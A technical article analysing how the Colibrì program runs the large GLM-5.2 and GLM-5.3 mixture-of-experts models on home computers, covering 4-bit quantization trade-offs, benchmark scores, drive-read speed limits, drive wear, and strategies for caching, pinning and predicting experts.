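The strongest evidence against 4-bit GLM-5.2 comes from Umans, a company that hosts models for programmers. Umans' *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* describes a trial from 29 June to 2 July 2026 in which volunteers used a 4-bit copy for their own work. The copy ran at over 200 tokens per second, and volunteers were delighted at first. One found the speed "intoxicating" but went back to the 8-bit version after about three hours of work because the 4-bit one kept making small mistakes. Another, who had changed nothing in their code, found that a workflow that was good with the 8-bit model now "seems dumb". Others saw the model's reasoning break down well before the conversation got long, and an earlier version of the post adds that reasoning sometimes leaked into the answer. Umans withdrew the 4-bit copy and kept the 8-bit version.

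Nvidia, which designed the NVFP4 format, had published five test results for such a copy, all within about a point of the 8-bit version. Umans attributes the contradiction to the length of the work. On a test question, rounding errors have one chance to affect the answer. But in a coding agent, where the model edits files and runs commands by itself, each step builds on the previous ones, so one bad step can spoil those that follow.

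To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose rounding causes one extra mistake in every 500 steps. On a test with 200 single-step questions, that would mean an average of 0.4 extra wrong answers, too few to notice. In a coding session with 300 steps that depend on one another, the chance of at least one extra mistake is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or 45 per cent. The model may correct some of its mistakes, which would reduce the damage, but a user could still notice the difference.

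canada-quant's result on SWE-bench Verified makes this explanation less convincing. The test asks an agent to repair faults in existing software over a series of steps, and the 4-bit copy solved 410 of the 500 tasks against 411 for the 8-bit version. If length were the whole story, some of the loss should have appeared there. The test could still have missed a loss of three or four points, and its tasks are shorter than an afternoon of someone's own work.

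Canada-quant's copy rounds only the weights to 4 bits, while Umans' copy also rounds activations, the intermediate numbers that pass through the model, to 4 bits as it runs. Each weight in Umans' copy is stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, positive or negative, instead of as one of a set of evenly spaced whole numbers. Each group of 16 weights is then multiplied by a shared scale. Including the scales, this takes 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Colibrì's gs64 files, so two copies of equal size can contain quite different errors.

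Umans' evidence has its own weaknesses. The volunteers knew which version they were using, Umans had told them in advance that the company was sceptical, and it published quotations rather than counts. But Umans had good reason to want the 4-bit copy to work, because it could then have served its busiest model to more people on the same hardware. The complaints are also specific, and they come from people who liked the 4-bit copy at first.

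Umans blames the lack of suitable training more than the format. A developer can train a model with the rounding switched on, so that the weights settle at values that still work after rounding. Moonshot AI did this throughout the later stages of training Kimi K2.7 Code. Nvidia's NVFP4 conversion of that model scored 74.3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 74.1 for the version Moonshot released. Z.ai used 4-bit training in only one stage of GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, and not in the reinforcement learning that followed.

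Colibrì's copy falls somewhere between these cases. It has 4-bit integer weights like canada-quant's and doesn't round activations as harshly as NVFP4 does. But it also rounds attention, and apparently doesn't compensate for the errors. The gs64 files seem likely to match the original model on short questions. The evidence is too thin to say whether they would in long coding sessions, which few people will run at a tenth of a token per second.

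### Going below four bits

The amount of data read sets the speed, so storing each weight in fewer bits should make the model run faster. Colibrì can also run GGUF files, a common format for models on home computers, and its documentation includes a 202 GB version of GLM-5.2 labeled "1-bit". The file actually averages about 2.2 bits per weight, because its makers keep the more sensitive parts at higher precision.

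The company Unsloth, which publishes many such files, measures them by how often the compressed model's most likely next token matches the original's. *GLM-5.2 GGUF Benchmarks!* reports a match rate of about 82 per cent for the 2-bit version and 76.2 per cent for the 1-bit one. Unsloth describes its larger 4-bit file as "generally lossless".

Migdał's *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* gives a reason to doubt that 76 per cent agreement is tolerable. He spent about $3,000 on rented graphics cards to test compressed versions of a much smaller model. The 4-bit version matched the original on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a computer's command line. The 2-bit version did somewhat worse. The smallest 1-bit version, for which Unsloth had reported around 72 per cent agreement, did no better than guessing on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. It did worse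 when allowed to reason for longer, because it often used up its allowance and returned an empty answer.

Large models usually tolerate rounding better than small ones, so GLM-5.2 may not collapse in the same way. Its score for matching tokens doesn't show whether it does, since a different token can be a harmless synonym or a wrong digit. Migdał's results do support 4 bits as a reasonable lower limit.

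### Does the program do the right calculation?

Even with perfect weights, a program could use them wrongly, for instance by applying a formula in the wrong order or reading the wrong part of a file, and its answers might still look fluent.

To guard against this, the project's automatic tests compare each engine with the model's reference implementation, the code that defines how the model should behave. Both programs run a "tiny fixture", a miniature model with the same structure and very few weights, and should produce the same output. This is a good way to catch mistakes in the formulas, and it takes seconds on an ordinary server.

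Tests on a miniature model can't reveal faults that appear only at full size. The full model has 75 layers of experts in a file of over 400 GB, so small differences have many more chances to add up. Results may also differ on long texts, because the GLM engine probably uses full attention for them, while Z.ai's code uses sparse attention.

JustVugg reported that all 141 parts of the full GLM-5.3 file were intact, and that the model loaded and wrote coherent text. With the same random seed, the model gave identical output whichever of two methods the program used to fetch the experts. This supports one of the project's main claims, that where an expert is stored affects only the speed. But JustVugg acknowledged that nobody had compared the full model's output with that of the reference code, token by token, and asked any reader who did so to send in the result.

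Such a comparison would need a server with many hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory to run the reference code at full size. Both programs would also have to use the same rounded weights. If one used Z.ai's original weights, it would be unclear whether a difference came from the rounding or from a bug.

Exact agreement isn't always the right standard. A graphics card adds numbers in a different order from the processor, which changes the last digits of a sum. Colibrì's processor code also rounds some activations that the graphics code keeps in 32 bits. According to colibrì's documentation, a long answer can therefore differ by a word between the two. The model then generates the rest of the answer from different text, so later words can differ too.

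Some faults don't come from the model's calculations. Colibrì used to give models that reason before answering the same output limit as models that don't. According to *JustVugg/colibri v1.10.0*, GLM-5.3 could use the entire limit on reasoning and stop before starting its answer. A user would see an empty or unfinished reply and might well blame the 4-bit weights. The limit for interactive use is now 16,384 tokens.

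### Was it a frontier model?

Tom's Hardware called GLM-5.2, the model that Colibrì runs, "frontier-level", meaning about as good as the best available. In June 2026 this description was fair but somewhat generous. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55, and the next-best open-weight models scored 44. That put GLM-5.2 third among the models people could use at the time. Anthropic had just suspended access to a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, which beat GLM-5.2 by a wide margin at producing business documents.

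GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 60 on the index, the same as Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. Z.ai published the scores in the other rows below, including its figures for competing models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 51 | 60 | 56 | 55 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 99.2 | – | 95.7 | 98.3 |
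| GPQA Diamond | 91.2 | – | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 85 | 84 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole program from a description) | 48.9 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 50.7 |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 58 | 70 |

GLM-5.2 matched the leading models in mathematics and came close in science, but fell behind on longer programming tasks, where GLM-5.3 made most of its gains. Comparisons across columns are rough because the two GLM models' scores come from different months and sometimes from different versions of a test.

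People outside Z.ai came to similar conclusions about GLM-5.2, with more reservations. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi placed it on average around Claude Opus 4.7, one version behind Anthropic's best generally available model. He noted that it did worse on tests that are hard to train for, and it came only 25th in a ranking of chat answers by human votes. In *validator bench glm 5.2*, okuvshynov asked models to write programs that check whether a file follows the rules of its format, and found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.5. He used a hosted copy because the model was far too slow on his own computer.

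By late 2026 the phrase no longer fits GLM-5.2. Within two months GLM-5.3 scored nine points higher, and the leading American companies have released stronger models since then. If the index stayed the same between June and August, GLM-5.3 was ahead of the two models that had outscored GLM-5.2 at its release. GLM-5.3 can reasonably count as close to the frontier of that summer, and Colibrì runs it on the same hardware.

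These scores also come from runs in which the model could reason at length. For its reasoning tests, Z.ai let GLM-5.2 write up to 163,840 tokens per answer, which would take nineteen days at 0.1 tokens per second. Migdał found that the amount of reasoning changed his smaller model's scores far more than rounding from 16 to 4 bits did. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on a laptop and turns reasoning off to get a reply the same day may therefore lose more quality that way than through the 4-bit weights. GLM-5.3 users can't turn reasoning off and can only reduce it to a low setting.

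## How one token is produced by reading experts from the drive

To produce a token, Colibrì works through GLM-5.2's 78 layers in order. The first three have no experts and run entirely from memory. In each of the other 75, the program goes through the same steps:

1. It computes attention, using weights and a KV cache that are already in memory, and adds the result to the token's list of 6,144 numbers.
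2. The layer's router scores all 256 experts for the updated list, and the program picks the eight with the best scores.
3. The program checks which of the eight are in the expert cache.
4. Loader threads read the missing experts from the drive. Meanwhile, the program runs the shared expert and the experts it found in the cache.
5. The program runs the missing experts once they have arrived.
6. Each expert has now produced its own list of 6,144 numbers. The program multiplies each list by a weight based on the expert's score, adds them all up with the shared expert's output, and adds the total to the token's list.

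Suppose there were only two experts, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and they put 2.0 and −1.0 in the same position of their lists. The sum for that position would be 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 1.1. The updated list then goes to the next layer. After the last layer, the program uses the output word table to turn the list into probabilities for the next token.

### Why the reads have to wait for the router

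Each layer's router chooses experts based on the result of that layer's attention, which depends on the previous layer's output, including the weighted sum of its experts' outputs. The program therefore can't be sure which experts layer 40 needs until it has finished layer 39 and run the attention in layer 40. It goes through this sequence 75 times per token.

A dense model doesn't have this problem, because each layer uses the same weights for every token. Aman's *Prefetching Weights in llama.cpp* describes a change to llama.cpp that fetches the next layer's weights while the current layer is computing. Colibrì has to predict which experts the next layer will use. JustVugg reports that 71.6 per cent of GLM-5.2's routing is predictable one layer ahead, but a wrong prediction wastes a read of 18.9 MB.

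The documentation for *flash moe*, a program that runs another large mixture-of-experts model on a Mac, shows how long the drive is idle between reads. A layer takes 4.28 milliseconds on average, and the program spends 2.41 of them reading the four experts that the router has just chosen. The drive is idle for the other 44 per cent of the time. Such pauses hardly matter on the July laptop, where reading eight experts takes about 150 milliseconds per layer. They matter more with a faster drive, which finishes its reads sooner and is then idle until the next router has run.

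### The time per token

A simple formula gives the speed:

time per token = missing experts × expert size ÷ drive speed + computation that doesn't overlap with reading

When the cache is empty, Colibrì must read all 600 experts from the drive. This takes 11.3 seconds at the roughly 1 GB per second that JustVugg reported for the July laptop, so the speed can't exceed 0.09 tokens per second, even before counting computation time.

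At 0.05 tokens per second, the lower end of the reported range, a token takes 20 seconds, so almost nine seconds was spent on computation or on reads that ran below full speed. At 0.1, the upper end, a token takes 10 seconds, less than the time needed to read all 600 experts. Unless 0.1 is rounded, about 70 of the experts must have come from memory.

The drive speed in the formula is the speed at which data reaches the program, which can be far below the drive's advertised speed. JustVugg warns people who use WSL, as Vincenzo did, not to keep the model in a Windows folder, because reading from there is many times slower than from the Linux disk. *I ran GLM-5.1 (754B, 176GB GGUF) on a 16GB RAM APU machine* describes a PC whose PCIe 3.0 drive delivered 0.65 GB per second, although drives of this type can often deliver around 3. The post attributes the low speed to the driver that Linux used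 for the drive's Windows file system.

### Where computation becomes the limit

Sleeping Robots timed the 128 GB desktop while it generated 24 tokens, skipping low-scoring experts and using about 331 experts per token. Expert calculations took 26.8 seconds, attention and everything else took 7.2, and waiting for the drive took 22.7. The calculations therefore took 3.4 milliseconds per expert. Without skipping, 600 experts would take 2.0 seconds per token, and attention and the rest would add 0.3.

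The table combines these 2.3 seconds with the reading time for an empty cache, assuming that the two don't overlap.

| Drive speed | Reading time per token | Speed from reading alone | Speed with 2.3 s of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 11.3 s | 0.09 tok/s | 0.07 tok/s |
| 3 GB/s | 3.8 s | 0.26 tok/s | 0.16 tok/s |
| 7 GB/s | 1.6 s | 0.62 tok/s | 0.26 tok/s |
| 12 GB/s | 0.9 s | 1.06 tok/s | 0.31 tok/s |

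On this machine, computation takes longer than reading once the drive delivers more than about 5 GB per second. Replacing a 7 GB/s drive with a 12 GB/s one would save only 0.7 seconds out of 3.9. If half of the experts came from the cache, the threshold would fall to about 2.5 GB per second.

The crossover also depends on the program's version. Sleeping Robots used version 1.0, which ran expert calculations at about 11 billion multiply-and-add steps per second, less than a twentieth of the peak that JustVugg later reported for one routine. JustVugg now lists 1.83 tokens per second for the same processor with a warm cache, or 0.55 seconds per token in total. If that result doesn't depend on skipping experts or guessing tokens ahead, the crossover for an empty cache is now at least 20 GB per second, faster than any single consumer drive.

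The desktop's timings can also be used to check the reading part of the formula. The cache held 68.7 per cent of the requested experts, which left about 104, or 2.0 GB, to read from the drive for each token. At the drive's measured speed of 2.89 GB per second, this should take 0.68 seconds, but the program waited 0.95 seconds. This is probably because the speed test used eight threads reading at once, while the model needed, on average, fewer than two experts per layer from the drive.

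On an old enough processor, computation limits speed even when the drive is slow. *Optimizing GLM for dual processor Westmere Xeon E5620* (tsp, 2026) describes running a modified Colibrì on a workstation with two processors from 2010. It initially took about 50 seconds to generate each token (0.02 tokens per second). Reading from the drive would account for little more than 11 of those seconds, even at 1 GB per second. tsp tripled the speed without changing the drive, mostly by rewriting calculations to use instructions that these processors support but Colibrì had not used. The largest single improvement, to the multiplication of small integers, made prompt processing 26 per cent faster.

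### Getting the full speed out of a drive

Colibrì's files keep an expert's three matrices together, so it fetches all 18.9 MB with a single request to the operating system. Other file formats scatter them. Borio (2026), in *I tried to run GLM-5.2 on a 64GB Mac*, found that one expert's 11.8 MB of data could be spread over about 2 GB of a GGUF file. Copying the most-used experts into a separate, compact file raised the speed from 2.18 to 2.28 tokens per second. But these runs apparently read nothing from the drive, because macOS already had the data in memory, so they don't show how much a better layout would help on a cold start.

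A solid-state drive contains many flash chips that can work at the same time if the drive has several requests to handle. A program that waits for each expert to load before requesting the next leaves many of those chips idle. Colibrì has a pool of loader threads, so it can request several missing experts at once.

giannisan, in *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf*, describes another program that reads GLM-5.2's experts from the drive, using io_uring, a Linux interface for queuing many requests. giannisan reports that it reaches 89 per cent of what the PCIe connection can carry and that its speed rises almost in proportion to the drive's. The other figures in that description make this doubtful. Each expert takes up about 10 MB and 30 per cent of requests hit the cache, so a token needs about 4 GB from the drive. At 0.4 tokens per second, that averages 1.7 GB per second, while the drive's connection can carry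 almost 8. If the program does reach 89 per cent while it is reading, the drive must be idle for most of each token, and a faster one would help much less than giannisan expects.

While the loader threads read, the processor can run the experts already in memory. Suppose a layer needs six experts from the cache and two from a 3 GB/s drive. At the desktop's speeds, the two reads take 13 milliseconds and the six calculations take 20, so the reads finish before the processor needs them. The layer's eight experts take 27 milliseconds in all, compared with 40 if the program finished reading before it started computing. The overlap helps least on a cold start, when reading takes longest, because the program has almost nothing to compute while it waits.

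Overlapping loading and calculation also helps less when a graphics card does the calculations. *FlashMoE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured about 3 milliseconds to load an expert from the drive and 0.16 to run it on the card, using much smaller models. Doing the whole calculation during loading would save only about a twentieth of the time. Colibrì has more to gain when it runs on a processor. On the old workstation, tsp found that a setting called PIPE, which apparently turns on this overlap, cut generation time from 570 to 487 seconds.

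Colibrì can also bypass the operating system's page cache, which keeps recently read file data in free memory. Linux normally reads data into this cache and then copies it into the program's own memory. With the setting `DIRECT=1`, Colibrì uses the Linux option O_DIRECT to skip the extra copy, but free memory then no longer holds experts that the program may soon need again.

The effect of O_DIRECT varies. It raised the read speed of Sleeping Robots' drive by only 3 per cent and made no real difference on tsp's workstation when PIPE was on. JustVugg says it often helps a lot on fast drives but makes no difference or makes things worse on others, and recommends testing it. This makes sense because copying a gigabyte within memory takes about the same time whatever the drive, so the copy takes up a larger share of the total time when the read is fast.

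On Macs, the best choice isn't clear either. The standard version of *flash moe* leaves all caching to macOS, whose page cache serves about 71 per cent of requests. According to its documentation, every custom cache tried was slower. But according to Remote OpenClaw's *Flash-MoE Inference Engine*, the same program bypasses the page cache for a smaller, 120 GB version of the model.

### Adding a second drive

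With a copy of the model on a second drive, Colibrì can read from both at once. JustVugg reports that two drives on independent controllers made token generation 37.5 per cent faster, which means each token took 27 per cent less time. If the drives were equally fast, the second should have halved the reading time, so reading must have taken about 55 per cent of the time per token with one drive. Even an infinitely fast drive would then have made that machine only about 2.2 times as fast.

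Adding a slower third drive did not increase speed, even though Colibrì gave it a smaller share of the reads. This may be because a layer can't finish until its last expert arrives. Suppose four experts are missing, each must be read whole from a single drive, and the slow drive takes three times as long as a fast one to read an expert. The two fast drives can fetch all four in the time each takes to read two, before the slow drive could deliver its first.

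The second copy of the current GLM-5.2 file takes up another 429 GB, although a partial copy on a smaller drive also works. adrian_b, a commenter on vforno's announcement, estimated that a mini-PC with one PCIe 5.0 drive and one PCIe 4.0 drive could read about 20 GB per second from both together. That would cut the reading time for a cold token to 0.6 seconds, though another commenter doubted that drives small enough for such machines could sustain those speeds.

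### Letting the operating system do the reading

A program can leave reads to the operating system through memory mapping, or mmap, which makes a file look as if it were all in memory. According to Occhialini's *Tuning Default MMAP Advice*, when the program uses part of such a file, the operating system looks for that page, a small block of data, in its page cache. If the page isn't there, a "page fault" occurs and the system reads the page from the drive. Pages on an ordinary PC are 4 KB, so one of Colibrì's experts would cover about 4,600 of them.

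llama.cpp uses mmap by default, and can therefore run a model larger than memory without any special code for experts. The post about GLM-5.1 shows this at an extreme. llama.cpp ran a 176 GB file on a PC with 16 GB of memory, used 8.34 GB at its peak, and took 22.7 seconds per token. The post estimates that each token needed 10 GB, which at 0.65 GB per second would take 15.3 seconds, and treats the rough agreement as proof that the drive was the limit. The drive probably was the main limit, but the remaining 7.4 seconds could be computation, page faults or both.

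Roxxik, another commenter on vforno's announcement, had compared the two methods and found that mmap produced many small reads, with too few at a time to keep the drive busy. It also stopped the program at each missing page, so the program couldn't request several experts at once, even though it had already selected them. Replacing mmap with explicit reads through io_uring made llama.cpp almost twice as fast. Remote OpenClaw's list of failed experiments with *flash moe* gives a larger difference, with mmap five times slower than explicit reads because of page faults.

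adrian_b agreed that explicit reads are fastest but argued that mmap can come close if the program tells the operating system what it will need. A Linux function called madvise does this. One of its options, MADV_WILLNEED, suggests that the system fetch a range of pages in advance, and another, MADV_POPULATE_READ, makes it load them. A program could use the second option for a whole expert as soon as the router has chosen it. This would deal with the small reads and, if several threads did it together, with the waiting as well. adrian_b gave no measurements, so how much of the gap it would close is unknown.

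Even with such hints, the operating system would decide what to discard when memory fills up. Roxxik advised locking the always-used weights in memory so that the system couldn't remove them to make room for experts. Colibrì's own expert cache lets the program decide which experts to discard.

### Drive wear

The documentation that came with vforno's announcement warned about drive wear. It described reads as safe but said that "the OS page cache can generate writes" and that heavy use could wear out cheaper drives sooner. A laptop running Colibrì all day at 1 GB per second reads 86 TB. Manufacturers typically guarantee a 1 TB consumer drive for around 600 TB of writes, so Colibrì would use up that allowance in a week if reads caused as much wear as writes.

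Reading experts from the drive doesn't wear it out. Flash memory stores data as electric charge in cells behind a thin insulating layer. Writing and erasing force charge through that layer and gradually damage it, while reading only checks how much charge is there. Very frequent reads can disturb neighbouring cells, so the drive occasionally rewrites a block to refresh it, but this adds little writing. Long periods of reading do heat the drive, and a hot drive slows down to avoid overheating.

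Several commenters rightly questioned the warning's explanation. The page cache is in memory, and when the system needs the space, it discards its copy of an expert, since the original is still in the file.

The computer starts writing to the drive when it runs short of memory and begins swapping, which means moving data from memory to the drive to free up space. Colibrì's expert cache is ordinary working memory, and the operating system has no record that the same data already exists in a file, so it may write cached experts back to the drive they came from. When a commenter suggested that the warning was really about swapping, vforno agreed.

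Tools such as `vmstat` on Linux show whether the system is swapping, and a lower memory limit for Colibrì should stop it. Commenters suggested two other precautions that would help less. Putting the model on a read-only partition protects the file, but the system can still swap to another part of the same drive. Putting it on an external drive moves the reading off a laptop's built-in drive, but the system will usually keep swapping to the built-in one.

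Colibrì does write some data to the drive. Downloading GLM-5.2 writes 429 GB once, and the program saves the KV cache so that a conversation can continue after a restart. The cache takes 0.18 MB per token, so a full day of generation on the July laptop would write about 1.4 GB.

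## Keeping, predicting and skipping experts

When an expert is already in memory, the July laptop avoids a read of about 19 milliseconds. Colibrì can avoid reads by keeping experts from earlier tokens that later tokens will also use. It can start some reads early by guessing which experts the next layer will use. It can also run fewer experts than the router selects, but that changes the model's calculations and possibly its answers.

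### Why some experts are worth keeping

Sleeping Robots ran GLM-5.2 with a cache holding 22 per cent of the experts, and the cache met 67.6 per cent of requests. It would have met 22 per cent if the router had picked experts at random. Caches do better than that because routers pick some experts more often than others and often pick the same ones for neighbouring tokens.

*Cacheable by Design?* (2026) measured both patterns in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 128 experts per layer that uses eight of them for each token. About half of the experts handled 95 per cent of the requests. On average, 44.4 per cent of a token's experts had also been used for the previous token. If experts were chosen at random, the overlap would be about 6 per cent. The paper gives a chance level of 22.3 per cent, presumably because it allows for some experts being used more often than others. If so, this uneven use explains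 about half of the overlap, and the rest comes from the tokens being adjacent.

*Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading* (Eliseev and Mazur, 2023) found that some experts in Mixtral, an older model with only eight experts per layer, were active for two to four tokens in a row, while others kept returning after gaps. *In-Depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-Fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (Lin, He and Chen, 2025) recorded which experts Mixtral chose during a short answer and concluded that an expert's overall popularity mattered much more than whether its uses came close together. One expert in the eighth layer was used for only one token of the answer.

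Colibrì has its own record of which experts GLM-5.2 uses, called the "expert atlas". The documentation cites the atlas as evidence that routing has measurable structure and credits contributors who repeated its runs, but gives no figures for that claim. The chat page has a live version with one cell per expert. A cell turns white when the current token uses that expert and amber if an earlier token in the answer used it.

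### Which expert to discard

When a layer's cache is full and the router picks an expert that isn't in it, the program has to discard one to make room. It could follow any of these rules, except the last:

- Least recently used (LRU): discard the expert that has gone unused the longest.
- Least frequently used (LFU): count how often each expert is needed and discard the one with the lowest count.
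- Pinning: never discard certain experts, and apply another rule to the remaining space.
- Belady's rule, published in 1966: discard the expert whose next use is furthest in the future. This requires knowing the future, so researchers can apply it only to recordings of past runs.

Colibrì gives each layer its own LRU cache and pins the experts that the user's past conversations needed most.

Suppose a layer's cache has room for three experts and, for simplicity, each token uses only one. Eight tokens in a row need A, A, B, C, D, A, B and D. When D is first needed, the cache contains A, B and C. LRU discards A, which the next token needs. A has been used twice and B and C once each, so LFU discards B, which was used less recently than C. Belady's rule discards C, which isn't needed again.

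| Rule | Experts read, in order | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | A, B, C, D, A, B | 6 |
| LFU | A, B, C, D, B | 5 |
| A pinned, LRU for the other two places | B, C, D, B | 4, plus A at startup |
| E pinned, LRU for the other two places | A, B, C, D, A, B, D | 7, plus E at startup |
| Belady's rule | A, B, C, D | 4 |

Pinning A works well here. Pinning E, which was used often in an earlier conversation but is useless in this one, is worse than pinning nothing.

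Giving each layer its own cache matters a great deal on a small machine. A single LRU cache shared by the whole model could discard each layer's experts before the next token reaches that layer, as it would with a dense model. Kumar simulates this in *The expert-cache cliff*, using routing records from OLMoE, a small model that uses 128 experts per token across its 16 layers. A shared cache with room for 102 experts gets no hits, while pinning the 102 most popular experts gives a hit rate of about 23 per cent. GLM-5.2 uses 600 experts per token and a 25 GB machine has room for about 530, so a shared LRU cache would probably be useless there.

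With separate caches for each layer, LRU can benefit from any overlap between neighbouring tokens. *ReMoE* (2026) proves that if a layer's cache can hold at least as many experts as one token uses, every expert shared by two consecutive tokens saves a read. The 25 GB machine can hold only about seven experts per layer and a token uses eight, so this guarantee doesn't apply, but the cache should still hold many of the shared experts. If GLM-5.2 had the same overlap as Qwen, the cache would avoid up to 265 of the 600 reads.

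Studies disagree about whether LRU or LFU is better, but the differences are small. *Cacheable by Design?* simulated a cache with room for 13.4 per cent of the experts and found a hit rate of 65.9 per cent for LRU and 60.1 per cent for LFU. Lin and colleagues found LFU slightly ahead on Mixtral, at 59.8 per cent against 58.2. Their cache held four of the eight experts in each layer, so choosing which experts to keep at random would have given a hit rate of 50 per cent. They also report that LFU made text generation 85 per cent faster on one graphics card but less than 1 per cent faster on another. A 1.6-point difference in hit rate can't explain the larger gain, so something else in the setup probably caused it.

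Combining the two rules doesn't help much either. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism* (2025) ranked experts by both recency and frequency, and improved the hit rate by only 1.5 per cent over LRU with 30 experts cached per layer. *Cache Management for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to stick with LRU, proving that no rule can do fundamentally better in the worst case for models of the usual shape. Real text is less demanding than the worst case, though, and a version of LRU adapted to the layers clearly beat the standard one in the paper's tests.

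### What knowing the future would be worth

Belady's rule shows how much caching could still improve. In the simulation for *Cacheable by Design?*, it had a hit rate of 79.1 per cent and needed 39 per cent fewer reads than LRU. Kim and colleagues report hit rates of 86 per cent for Belady's rule and about 73 for LRU, or 48 per cent fewer reads. Bacon, Calanzone and Larouche (2026), in *Fewer Expert Transfers Without Changing Routing*, found a reduction of 52 per cent on OLMoE, from 9.6 expert copies per token to 4.6. Zhang (2026), in *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching*, found a reduction of 44 to 46 per cent compared with the best practical rule. Perfect knowledge of future requests would therefore roughly halve the reads, and could nearly double the speed of a machine that spends almost all its time reading.

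Bacon and colleagues found that knowing just the next 16 tokens' requests achieves 96 per cent of the saving, but predicting them is hard. A rule based on counts of past requests achieved 27 per cent, and a small trained network that also used the router's scores achieved 32 to 33 per cent. Zhang trained a network to predict how long each cached expert would go unused, but it caused more reads than the simple rules. It picked the best expert to discard 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for random choices and about 21 per cent for LRU.

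Kim and colleagues had more success with FlashMoE, which also reads experts from the drive. They first found that LRU kept experts for four or five tokens after they had stopped being useful, and that 34.2 per cent of those it discarded were needed again within five tokens. With Belady's rule, the figure was 0.1 per cent.

FlashMoE replaces LRU with a small neural network, trained in these steps:

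1. Run the model on 512 questions from the TriviaQA collection and record which experts it uses.
2. For each expert at each token, calculate a recency score (1 divided by the number of tokens since its last use) and a frequency score (its number of uses divided by that of the most used expert).
3. Apply Belady's rule to the recording to find out which experts should have been discarded.
4. Train the network to predict those choices from the two scores.

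When the cache is full, FlashMoE discards the expert with the highest predicted score. The network needs so little computation that it can run while the drive is reading.

On OLMoE, this improved the hit rate, in relative terms, by up to 21 per cent over LRU and 51 per cent over LFU. Together with the reported reductions in reading, these improvements correspond to hit rates of about 62 per cent for FlashMoE, 51 per cent for LRU and 41 per cent for LFU. Text generation was 22 per cent faster than with LRU on OLMoE and 7 per cent faster on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

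The new rule therefore accounts for little of the paper's headline result, a speed up to 2.6 times that of earlier systems. That figure comes from comparing FlashMoE with llama.cpp and two research systems, Fiddler and DAOP, on a PC with a 7.4 GB/s drive and a 16 GB graphics card. Kim and colleagues deliberately left only about 1 GB of main memory free. Fiddler and DAOP were designed to keep the model in main memory, so the test suited FlashMoE much better.

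The trained rule also may not work as well for Colibrì. The two test models have 7 and 30 billion parameters, compared with 744 billion for GLM-5.2. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the network was not tested on a different kind of text.

### Does Colibrì get faster with use?

According to its documentation, Colibrì "gets faster the more you use it", which could refer to two effects. One is that any cache that starts out empty fills up during a conversation, so later tokens need fewer reads. The other, the only one that can build up over weeks, comes from counting how often each expert is used. Colibrì saves these counts in a file called `.coli_usage` after every turn, and uses them to choose the pinned experts and, if there is a graphics card, to fill its memory at startup.

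There is good evidence that a warm cache speeds up generation. The documentation reports that on a 25 GB machine, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.2, takes 44 seconds per token with a cold cache and about 20 with a warm one. It doesn't separate the effect of pinning experts from that of the ordinary cache.

Sleeping Robots saw almost no improvement from one run to the next. The best configuration went from 0.40 to 0.42 tokens per second, and the full-routing configuration went from 0.31 to 0.30. This was a poor test of learning, because each run generated only 24 tokens and the tester deleted the usage file between configurations. The same post mentions users who went from 0.06 to 1.1 tokens per second over many turns. If reading took up nearly all the time at first, the cache hit rate would have had to rise from almost zero to about 95 per cent. That is far above the other hit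 rates reported here, so those users probably had much more memory or changed other settings too.

The project is more cautious in its list of open research questions, where it says that learned pins "improve repeated workloads, but can overfit a prompt". That is, the pins can match past prompts so closely that they suit new ones badly.

This matters more when different kinds of text need different experts. In *Cacheable by Design?*, ordinary prose, mathematics and medical text shared many of their most used experts, with similarity scores of 0.33 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical. Code scored only 0.11 to 0.16 against the others. If someone uses Colibrì for months to write letters and then asks for a program, most of the pinned experts may be useless. The *moe hot cache usage guide*, written for a modified llama.cpp with a similar feature, warns that experts selected from chats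 can be worse for coding, and vice versa.

Zhang argues that some of these comparisons may be misleading because researchers often build a test set by putting different content into the same instruction, and models tend to begin their answers to such prompts with the same words. In one category, 4 of 16 answers had an identical first 63 tokens. When Zhang compared only answers with different wording, the similarity of experts within one category fell from 0.229 to 0.092, barely above the 0.078 between categories. Some of the apparent link between experts and topics therefore comes from repeated text. For the same reason, a speed test that repeats one prompt will overstate how well learned pins work in normal use.

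Pinning experts also leaves less space for recently used ones. In *Cacheable by Design?*, a cache of only pinned experts answered 59.2 per cent of requests, compared with 65.9 per cent for LRU. On a 25 GB machine, pinning three experts per layer would leave room for only about four others.

The pins will probably help somewhat if a user keeps asking for similar things, but they may not help, or may even slow the model down, if the user often switches between prose and code. The project is asking for a test that would settle this by learning the pins in some conversations and measuring the speed in others, covering code, chat, several languages and long texts.

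### Guessing the next layer's experts

Colibrì can start reading an expert before the router selects it. Each layer only adds to the token's list of numbers, so the list usually changes little from one layer to the next. A program can therefore run the next layer's router on the current list and get a fair guess at which experts it will select. Lin and colleagues tried this on Mixtral, and 84.6 per cent of the guesses were right, but they tested only one prompt and didn't load any experts early.

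JustVugg's figure for GLM-5.2 is 71.6 per cent. If this is the share of experts guessed correctly, the program gets between five and six of a layer's eight experts right. It reads two or three it doesn't need, then reads the right ones as well. With an empty cache, this makes about 770 reads per token instead of 600, or 14.6 GB instead of 11.3 GB.

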